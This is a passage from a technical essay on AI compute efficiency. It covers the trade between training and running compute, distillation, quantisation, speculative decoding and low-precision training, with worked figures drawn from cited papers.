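| Tree search (the board game Hex) | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning (images) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated attempts, all checked (programming) | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated attempts, few checked (programming) | 10-fold | 28-fold |

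A game-playing program that uses tree search to look ahead through possible moves can make up for a weaker network by searching more. Pruning removes the smallest weights from a trained model and retrains the rest, usually several times. Removing a fifth of the weights in each round until a tenth remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

The figures for overtraining come from the original Chinchilla constants. The refitted law gives a similar range, with about 10 times the training compute reducing running compute 4.5-fold. But the refitted law rules out another of Villalobos and Atkinson's examples, in which a hundredfold increase in training compute lets a model match Chinchilla's quality with a tenth of the compute to run, because that model would have only 7 billion parameters. The thousandfold figure for checked attempts is the least certain, because it extrapolates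 to twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics test extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each method to cut either training or running compute by about a factor of ten, while raising the other by somewhat more than ten. Methods that work in the same way don't combine well. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, for example, so a developer who has used one has less to gain from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit for combinations at a factor of 100 to 1,000, unless checking answers takes little compute.

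Overtraining combines well with repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5 per cent of the time therefore has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 27 attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixed both a training budget (6ND) and a running budget (2Nk), so a smaller model could make more attempts. On one word-prediction test, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts scored 49.9 per cent. The best compute-optimal model, which had 455 million parameters and could make only about two attempts, scored 27.3 per cent.

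The overtrained models scored highest on all eight tests, including when the researchers repeated three of them after training the models further on the task. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and many of the scores were below 10 per cent. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

### How to divide a compute budget

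In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues that if training and running compute are exchangeable, a developer should not put nearly all its compute into one of them. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving users, and that ten times as much training compute would cut the compute needed for the same service to a tenth. The company could use 10 units on each and reduce its total from 101 to 20.

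The best division depends on the exchange rate. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^b lets a developer divide running compute by 10^a for the same performance. Small moves in either direction leave the total unchanged only when:

a × running compute = b × training compute

Training should then take a share of a ÷ (a + b). If ten times as much training compute cuts running compute by a factor of 100, a is 2 and b is 1, so training should take two thirds of the budget. One side should get ten times as much as the other only if the exchange rate is ten to one, which is far from most measured rates.

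OpenAI's figures at the time were consistent with this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that period were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating about 30 trillion.

Spending at Anthropic also looks roughly balanced. Epoch AI cites press reports that put Anthropic's training costs at $4.1 billion, out of projected total expenses of about $9.7 billion for 2025. The remaining $5.6 billion includes staff, so serving users can't have cost much more than 1.4 times as much as training. But "training" here covers more than the models that users see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments improve methods for later models, and Erdil's trade-off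 between one model's training and its use doesn't determine how many experiments a company should run.

The argument also assumes that companies can predict demand, that a FLOP costs the same in training and in use, and that developers can still reduce running compute by adding training compute. Erdil considers the last assumption the most likely to fail. Under the refitted scaling law, the extra training compute needed to shrink a model rises as the model gets smaller. At half Chinchilla's size, making the model 1 per cent smaller takes about 0.9 per cent more training compute, so the two budgets should be nearly equal. At a quarter of Chinchilla's size, it takes about 4 per cent more, and the developer should use four times as much compute for running the model as for training it. A company that has already overtrained heavily and still has growing demand will therefore use a growing share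 of its compute to serve users, unless it finds new ways to trade training compute for running compute.

### Separating a trade from an advance

The ways to reach a given ability with today's methods form a curve when plotted by training compute and running compute per task. Overtraining moves a developer along the curve towards more training compute and less running compute, and choosing longer answers from a less heavily trained model does the reverse. Algorithmic progress moves the curve itself, so that the same ability takes less of one kind of compute without more of the other.

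Training compute shows whether a developer has made a model smaller through better methods or only by moving along the old curve. Suppose a new model with 35 billion parameters matches Chinchilla's loss and needs half as much compute per token to run. If it took 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 1.3 times as much as Chinchilla, the developer has only moved along the old curve. If it took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as Chinchilla, better methods have reduced the training compute needed for a model of that size and quality by a factor of 1.3. If it took half as much as Chinchilla, the reduction is a factor of 2.6.

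For reasoning models, running compute must account for the number of tokens per task. A model that matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute but generates 30 times as many tokens is not ten times more efficient overall. Reasoning training was still an advance, because it let models turn extra tokens into correct answers much more effectively than before. Any gains from lengthening the answers afterwards come from using more compute rather than from greater efficiency.

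Price studies measure what it costs to run a model, but not what it costs to train one. Part of the threefold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found is therefore probably due to developers using more compute once, during training, so that the model would need less each time it ran.

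## Distillation: training small models on the output of large ones

Distillation, like overtraining, is a way to make a small model more capable. It trains the small model, called the student, on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student can then reach a given quality with far less training of its own, but somebody has to train the teacher first.

An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. However, making DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took about 103 per cent as much compute as training BERT alone.

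### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. After "for lunch she had a bowl of", a page might continue with "soup", even though "rice" was almost as likely. A large teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that even the very small probabilities are informative. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one far higher than it gives "carrot", and such ratios show how the classifier generalises.

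To pass this on, the developer trains the student to minimise the following loss on each token:

loss = (1 − λ) × [−ln q(actual next token)] + λ × [−Σ p(x) × ln q(x)]

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The part weighted by 1 − λ is the ordinary pretraining loss. The part weighted by λ is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. (Hinton and colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that small ones counted for more. Recent experiments with language models mostly skip this step.)

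A small model learns more per token by matching the teacher's probabilities, because the token that appears in the text is only one random draw. Suppose "soup" follows such phrases 30 per cent of the time. A model would need roughly 230 comparable passages to estimate that figure to within about 3 percentage points from text alone. The teacher provides an estimate with the first passage, though it may be wrong.

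Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. They then repeated this training with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set.

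The student can also train on text written by the teacher, using the ordinary loss. This requires only the teacher's answers, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the probabilities secret. Each token is again a single draw, and the extra information comes from the text's content, such as every step of a solution where a web page might give only the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 problems with answers written by a larger reasoning model. The student reached 60 per cent on AIME, but reaching 70 per cent would have required an estimated 2 million problems.

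A weakness of this approach is that the student is trained only on text that the teacher generated. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training data contains no examples of how to recover, and its errors accumulate.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade each token. The reward for a token is ln p − ln q, so the student is penalised for choosing a token to which the teacher assigns a much lower probability than the student does. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for the whole answer, which doesn't show where the mistake was.

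Distillation can improve a small model with much less compute than reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 55.0 per cent on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent using 1,800.

Thinking Machines Lab found a similar advantage. Raising a student's AIME score from 60 to 70 per cent by on-policy distillation took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's grading. Training on more teacher-written text instead would take an estimated 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the student's training, about nine times as much. If the teacher also had to write that text, the total would be 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about thirty times as much. None of these figures includes training the teacher.

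### When a teacher is worth its cost

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss. In simplified form:

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on with the teacher's help. The factor g measures how hard it is for the student to imitate the teacher, and it grows as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could achieve alone. A better teacher therefore lowers one term and raises the other. As the teacher improves, the student improves up to a point and then gets worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

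Later experiments support the capacity gap but differ on whether only the teacher's loss matters. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3 per cent, while one with 8 billion parameters and a lower loss improved it by only 2.8 per cent.

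The compute for one student has three parts. With S for the student and T for the teacher, they are roughly:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The total compute for distillation includes training the student, running the teacher on the student's training text, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can beat ordinary training when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but ordinary training matches it once the student has enough compute or text. The amount needed rises with the student's size. When they counted the teacher's whole training toward one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total compute.

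The compute needed to run the teacher can by itself outweigh the benefit of distillation. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the best teachers reduced the student's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 4.3 per cent on text like its training data. Their results for ordinary training suggest that about 40 to 50 per cent more text would give the same improvement. One of those teachers has 3.8 billion parameters, and running it adds 75 per cent to the student's training compute. By this measure, a developer would do better to train the student for longer without a teacher, unless good text had run out. The gains were larger on kinds of text unlike the training data.

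### One student, several training bills

The amount of training a small model appears to need can depend heavily on whether its parent's training is counted. *Ministral 3* (2026), for example, describes how the French company Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from a 24-billion-parameter parent. Mistral pruned the parent, trained the smaller model to match the parent's probabilities, then pruned it again for the next size down. Each of the three models took between 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.

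In Mistral's tests, the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.3 per cent on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, against 79.4 for the Qwen3 model of the same size. It did better on competition mathematics, scoring 62.6 per cent against 57.6. The two models are therefore close enough in quality for a comparison of their training compute.

The table uses 3 trillion tokens for the student, the top of Mistral's range, and assumes, purely for illustration, that Mistral trained the parent on 10 trillion. Training Qwen3 8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule.

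| What the training bill includes | Ministral 3 8B | Saving compared with Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 12-fold |
| Plus running the teacher on the student's data | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 6-fold |
| Plus a third of the teacher's training | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.25-fold |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | none |

The second row would be the same if the teacher had generated the 3 trillion tokens itself, because generating a token takes about as many operations as reading one. Splitting the teacher's compute equally among the three students assigns a third to each. Even the last row omits some compute, because the 8-billion-parameter model began as a pruned version of the 14-billion one and inherited some of that model's training. The comparison with Qwen3 8B may also exaggerate the savings, because Qwen3 8B trained on 4,500 tokens per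 parameter, a level at which extra text adds little.

Running the student takes 16 billion FLOP per token in every row, so users get the same benefit however the training compute is counted, but the choice of row affects what that benefit implies about training efficiency. Published estimates usually follow the first row. That row suits a company deciding whether to train another small model from a teacher it already owns, although the company should also count the compute used to generate the teacher's output. The row is unsuitable for estimating how much compute it would take to reach the same ability from scratch.

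Nvidia found the same contrast in a family of three models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), each of the two smaller models needed 40 times fewer training tokens than it would have needed from scratch. Training all three took only 1.8 times less compute, because the largest model still needed its full training.

Pruning alone gives the student a head start, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested how much of it remains when the original model's training tokens are counted. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, cut it roughly in half, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens of ordinary text, without a teacher. With one method of narrowing the network, the result averaged 66.3 per cent on eight benchmarks. A model of the same shape trained from scratch averaged 59.9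 per cent with 50 billion tokens and 67.5 per cent with 250 billion, the total used to produce the pruned model.

Pruning produced the better model for only two of the four methods that remove whole parts of the network; training from scratch did better against the other two. Removing individual weights kept more of an advantage over training from scratch but brings little speed-up on ordinary hardware. Matching the number of tokens favours pruning, because the larger parent model needs more compute per token. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens took almost 40 per cent less compute than the whole pruning pipeline.

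### Does distillation explain the fall in running costs?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model at fixed quality falls roughly threefold each year. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better "mini" models, which reach scores that used to require larger models. Byrnes does not quantify how much of the fall comes from distillation.

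One commenter objected that distillation should have given small models a single jump in performance when developers first adopted it, and that since then they have presumably improved only as fast as large models. For example, the improvement from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash would match the improvement from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro.

Byrnes replied with a hypothetical case in which Alice distils an older version of Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer version into one with 40 billion. Bob's better teacher could make up for the smaller student, so both models might score the same, and Bob's would cost 60 per cent less to run. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size, but thought it mostly reflected better data.

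The two positions are compatible. Even if distillation always gives small models the same advantage, a student of fixed size can improve each year because its teachers do. In that case, the yearly fall in cost comes from progress in the largest models, which distillation transfers to smaller ones.

The capacity gap is a bigger problem for Byrnes, whose explanation requires Bob's student to keep benefiting from better teachers. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a student with half a billion parameters scored 40.8 per cent on mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but only 37.7 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. Mistral's results for *Ministral 3* are more favourable, since a stronger teacher produced a stronger student in post-training, though not in pretraining. Byrnes's explanation is therefore most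 plausible for skills that models acquire late in training, such as solving mathematics problems step by step.

Judging by the growth in tokens per parameter, overtraining may also have cut running costs by about 1.5-fold a year. That would leave only a twofold yearly fall for everything else, including distillation, better serving software and sparser models. Byrnes could still be right, but only if distillation accounts for most of that twofold fall. Distillation and overtraining are also hard to separate, because developers can use both on the same small model.

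Byrnes's claim implies that costs should fall more slowly if frontier models stop improving. The slowdown would begin only after developers finished distilling the best existing teachers, and gains from other methods would continue. This prediction hasn't had a proper test, because post-training kept making OpenAI's models better teachers even while their pretraining loss barely fell.

Even a slowdown would be ambiguous, because whatever held back frontier models might also hold back other ways of cutting costs. A better test would compare developers who have access to stronger teachers with similar developers who don't. If Byrnes is right, the cost of achieving a fixed score should fall much faster for developers with that access.

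### Catching up and moving ahead

A student that matches its teacher is strong evidence of catch-up progress but much weaker evidence of frontier progress. Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers a field whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to match the model from that run, but it doesn't let a developer train a more capable one with 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying that budget by the 12-fold saving in the table would give an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but there is no teacher at that level to distil from.

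However, students can surpass their teachers. Bao and colleagues trained small models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used them as teachers to grade the answers of larger students. In every pair, the student ended up scoring higher than its teacher. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7 per cent with a half-billion-parameter teacher.

With a teacher of its own size, though, the same student reached 87.3 per cent, about the same as with direct reinforcement learning. The small teacher provided part of the improvement with less compute, but didn't raise the best score the student could reach. Distilling through a chain of increasingly large models did no better than using the smallest teacher directly. These were single runs on mathematics, with models far smaller than frontier models.

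In pretraining, Lu and Liu found that even a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student reduced the student's perplexity, by 1 per cent on familiar text and 3.5 per cent on other text. This gain is equivalent to training on roughly 10 to 25 per cent more text, while running the teacher adds a third to the student's compute. Such a teacher could help a frontier developer that has plenty of chips but is short of good text. Lu and Liu note that the best teacher for a new frontier model is often the previous generation.

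The stronger case for frontier progress rests on synthetic data that a model couldn't produce reliably in one attempt. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 5 per cent of the time and a program can check its answers. It needs 20 attempts on average for each correct solution, and its successor can train on the solutions that pass. Byrnes similarly describes using answers that took a long time to think through to train a model that thinks for less time. A commenter compares this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games against itself. The commenter counts the gain as algorithmic progress because the new data came from a better algorithm.

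A company can also combine the strengths of its own models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, a much larger model without o3's reasoning training. If so, distillation helped give o3 abilities that neither ordinary pretraining nor GPT-4.5 had provided.

Whether such a gain also counts as an improvement in training efficiency depends on the compute used to make the data. If a 100-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of correct solutions and discards 19 attempts of similar length for each one it keeps, generating the data takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Leaving out the discarded attempts would therefore omit compute equal to nearly two thirds of that training run.

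## Quantisation and faster serving of an unchanged model

Overtraining and distillation both produce a new, smaller model. A provider can also cut the cost of running the model it already has, by storing the weights more compactly or using the chips more fully. These are the clearest inference-only gains, because they come after the developer has paid for training. Some of the same techniques now also reduce the cost of training, especially of reinforcement learning.

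### Storing weights with fewer bits

Models commonly come out of training with 16-bit weights. Quantisation replaces each weight with one of a few allowed values, at most 16 of them in a 4-bit format. The simplest method divides a group of weights by a shared scale and rounds:

- stored value = round(weight ÷ scale)
- recovered weight = stored value × scale

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.07 and 0.70, and the stored values must be integers from −7 to 7. A scale of 0.1 turns the largest weight into 7. The software stores 1, −4, 1 and 7, which the chip converts back to 0.1, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1, and the three smallest weights would all become zero. Quantisation software therefore gives each small block of weights its own scale, so that an unusually large weight reduces precision only in its own block.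 A block typically contains 128 weights, so a 16-bit scale adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. Nvidia's 4-bit format NVFP4 uses blocks of 16.

Newer methods improve on plain rounding. They choose the rounded weights so that each layer's outputs stay close to the originals, which requires running some sample text through the model (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*). If quality still falls too far, the developer can use quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to them. This does not make training cheaper, because the multiplications still use 16-bit numbers.

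Quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 35. The number of parameters and the operations per token stay the same, but decoding for a single user is limited by the time it takes to read the weights, which are now a quarter of the size. At 4 bits the model fits on one H100, which can read it in about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 21 milliseconds for two H100s at 16 bits, so the chip time per token falls fourfold. A single chip also doesn't have to exchange partial results with others, and avoiding that exchange can bring a larger gain than quantisation itself, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026).

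The advantage shrinks as the provider adds users. If only the weights are in 4 bits, the chip converts them back before multiplying, and the arithmetic takes as long as before. With short texts, the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic falls from about 295 users to about 74. Above 295 users, the smaller weights save no time.

Providers that want fast responses use smaller batches than that. Erdil modelled a provider that serves Llama 3 70B on H100s at $2 an hour and balances speed against price.

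| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 13 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 7 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

Quantising from 16 bits to 4 makes the service about 50 per cent faster and cuts its cost to a third. This saving was possible because utilisation at 16 bits was only about 17 per cent.

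### What rounding does to quality

Quantising a model to 8 bits usually lowers its quality too little to matter. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy, 8-bit integers lowered it by 1 to 3 per cent, and 4-bit weights did as well as 8-bit ones in many cases. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) covers reasoning models, which might be more fragile because one error can derail the rest of a long chain of reasoning. It reports that 4-bit weights lowered a small model's average score by only 1.36 points, but that the losses became serious at 3 bits.

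Most later research on the subject starts from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They treat precision as a kind of model size. A model trained at P bits performs like a smaller model at full precision:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures sensitivity to rounding. The formula includes a cube because the experiments rounded three things: the weights, the activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) and the cached keys and values.

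They found a different pattern when they quantised a model after training:

added loss = C × (D^u ÷ N^v) × e^(−P/w)

Here C, u, v and w are fitted constants. Since u and v are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter, so overtrained models are damaged more. Beyond some point, further training makes the quantised model worse, because the extra rounding damage exceeds the benefit of the extra text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, leaving less that rounding can safely remove. If so, the savings from overtraining and quantisation partly cancel out in the small, heavily trained models that are meant to be cheap to run.

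Those experiments stopped at 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one model, SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit quantisation stayed almost level for about 10 trillion tokens. It then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, at the end of training.

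Kumar's team had used a schedule that lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated part of that work but lowered the rate only at the end, the damage from quantisation grew more slowly with training data in a 70-million-parameter model and hardly grew in a 160-million-parameter one. Keeping the learning rate higher, or averaging the weights of several versions of a model, also reduced the damage. The extra damage in overtrained models therefore results at least partly from how developers train them.

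*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), however, found that the error from 4-bit weights and activations still grew with the amount of training text, even in models trained with rounding. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) keeps the 2024 law's notion of effective parameters but gets a considerably better fit with a simpler formula. It also notes that other researchers found the 2024 law a poor fit for floating-point formats, which recent chips use.

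### Batching and smaller caches

Early serving software waited for the longest answer in a batch to finish before starting the next batch, which left chips partly idle. Current software avoids this with continuous batching, in which a new request replaces each one that finishes.

With long texts, memory for the KV cache limits the size of the batch. For each token, an ordinary transformer stores:

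cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer, each with its own learned weights. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, but every group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. That leaves eight key-value heads per layer, each with 128 numbers of two bytes, which gives the model's 327,680 bytes per token. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times as large, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens would take 336 gigabytes, more than half the memory of a server with eight H100s.

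Sharing also lets several heads use each byte the chip reads. Erdil's formula gives eight operations per byte for groups of eight heads at 16 bits. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte for full utilisation, so its utilisation on very long texts is still below 3 per cent, however many users it serves at once.

DeepSeek-V3 goes further and stores a compressed vector from which the model can compute the keys and values of all its heads. Its cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with shared keys and values. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading Mistral's cache costs at least $6.06 per million output tokens, and Erdil expects DeepSeek-V3 to be about six times cheaper to run at such lengths. The compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic in attention but reduces memory traffic, so a FLOP count would make it look less efficient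 even though it saves the user a lot of money.

Unlike weight quantisation, shared or compressed keys and values have to be designed into the model before training. They still count as inference-only gains, because they shrink the key-value cache, which pretraining doesn't use. A provider can also quantise the cache of a finished model, and going from 16 bits to 8 halves its size.

### Speculative decoding

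A model can check several tokens in one pass much faster than it can generate them one by one, for the same reason that it processes a prompt quickly. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next g tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass.

If the large model gives probability p to a guessed token and the draft model gave it q, the software always accepts the token when p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p ÷ q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model does. The output then has the same probability distribution as the large model's own. If the software accepts the whole draft, the large model's pass over the draft also supplies one more token.

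Each pass therefore yields at least one token. If every guess has the same chance a of acceptance, the pass yields a second token with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives the sum:

expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, the average is 3.4. Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, since the average cannot exceed five at this acceptance rate.

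Speculative decoding saves time by reading the large model from memory less often, though it requires more arithmetic. Suppose Llama 3 70B runs at 16 bits with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as its draft model. In each round, the small model writes four tokens and the large one processes five, which takes about 764 billion operations. With 3.4 tokens accepted per round, that is 227 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion in ordinary decoding. But the chips read the large model's 140 gigabytes only once per round and the small model's 16 gigabytes four times, which comes to 61 gigabytes per accepted token instead of 140. A single user would get answers about 2.3 times as fast, with 62 per cent more operations. In a batch so large that arithmetic limits the speed, the method would slow everyone down.

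Measured speed-ups from speculative decoding also shrink as batch size grows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several variants in vLLM, a widely used serving program. One variant made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generate tokens 1.73 times as fast at a batch size of 1, but only 1.21 times as fast at 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a steeper decline for a model working as a coding agent, with a speed-up of more than 2.5 times at a batch size of 1 and a net slowdown above 32. The batch size at which the method stops helping depends on the workload, partly because acceptance rates vary. Liu and colleagues found that these rates differ between kinds of task, requests and even positions in the same answer.

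For a busy service, speculative decoding mainly increases speed. In one of Erdil's examples, it raises the speed for each user of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens stays at about 51 cents.

### Training with 8 and 4 bits

Low precision speeds up training only if the chip multiplies the low-precision numbers directly. The training software therefore has to round the activations as well as the weights, and to get the full speedup it must also round the numbers in the backward pass. In theory, halving the bits doubles the speed, but the actual gain is smaller because other parts of training don't speed up.

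Estimates of the best precision have fallen as methods improved. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget, and estimated that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a more stable way to train with rounding, and found that about 4 bits was best with this method.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) argued that the best precision does depend on the training budget. Earlier laws had treated rounding as a loss of effective parameters or effective data, which a developer can make up by using more of either. The paper adds an error that neither can remove. In its example, a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. The best available value is 0, yet training keeps returning the weight to 1 on every fourth step, however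 long it continues. As models get larger and train for longer, their other errors shrink but this one does not, so higher precision becomes worthwhile.

Their law predicted the losses of larger models better than the previous best law. If 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit and 4-bit is three times as fast, the law implies that training runs above about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of Chinchilla's training compute, should use 8 bits throughout. But that threshold was extrapolated from training runs of at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

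Results for 4-bit training were more favourable in a much larger run. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The model matched an 8-bit version on benchmarks, and its loss stayed close to the 8-bit version's, with a small gap opening late in training.

Even a slightly higher loss can cancel the time saved by training in 4 bits. With the best 4-bit method that Kim and colleagues tested, a model with 430 million parameters had a loss of 3.280, compared with 3.245 at 16 bits. By the refitted Chinchilla law, closing that gap would take roughly a quarter more training text, though this is only a rough guide because the law comes from different text. Training in 4 bits would then have to be more than 1.25 times as fast to save any time. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speed-up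 of only about 20 per cent over 16 bits from training mostly in 4 bits. Its developers switched back to 16 bits for the last quarter of the training text.

Training in 8-bit or 4-bit precision does not reduce the number of operations. A developer who adds training text to make up for rounding performs more operations, and saves money only because each one is cheaper. Estimates of training efficiency based on FLOP therefore miss any savings from lower precision.

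### Generating text to train on

Reinforcement learning requires inference during training, because as the model changes, it must keep generating new attempts at each problem. It generates them with the same kind of serving software that handles users' requests.

In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent of each training step. In its own tests, generation took 49 per cent with ordinary answers and 58 per cent with long chains of thought. The share rises with answer length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a programming model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent at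 32,000 or more. Scoring can also take a noticeable share. In *RollPacker* (2025), on a task where another language model judged the answers, generation took 71 per cent of the time, scoring 7 per cent and updating the weights 22 per cent.

Developers of large models divide their chips between generation and training accordingly. The AI company Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on its model Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports using 3.9 to 5.4 chips for generation for every chip used for training, so generation took 80 to 84 per cent of the total. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on a model that operates computers, describes splitting 512 chips evenly between the two.

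These are shares of time or chips, and generation's share of operations is much lower. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every token the model writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If it still takes 80 per cent of the chip time, each chip performs operations about 12 times as fast in training as in generation. This is partly because decoding is slow and partly because chips sit idle, since in the simplest arrangement the developer cannot update the weights until the model has finished its longest attempt.

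Faster serving can therefore lower the cost of training. If generation takes 80 per cent of the chip time in reinforcement learning and becomes twice as fast, the whole process needs 40 per cent less chip time. If reinforcement learning makes up half the cost of training a model, the total cost falls by 20 per cent. If generation takes only 50 per cent of the chip time in reinforcement learning, the total cost falls by 12.5 per cent.

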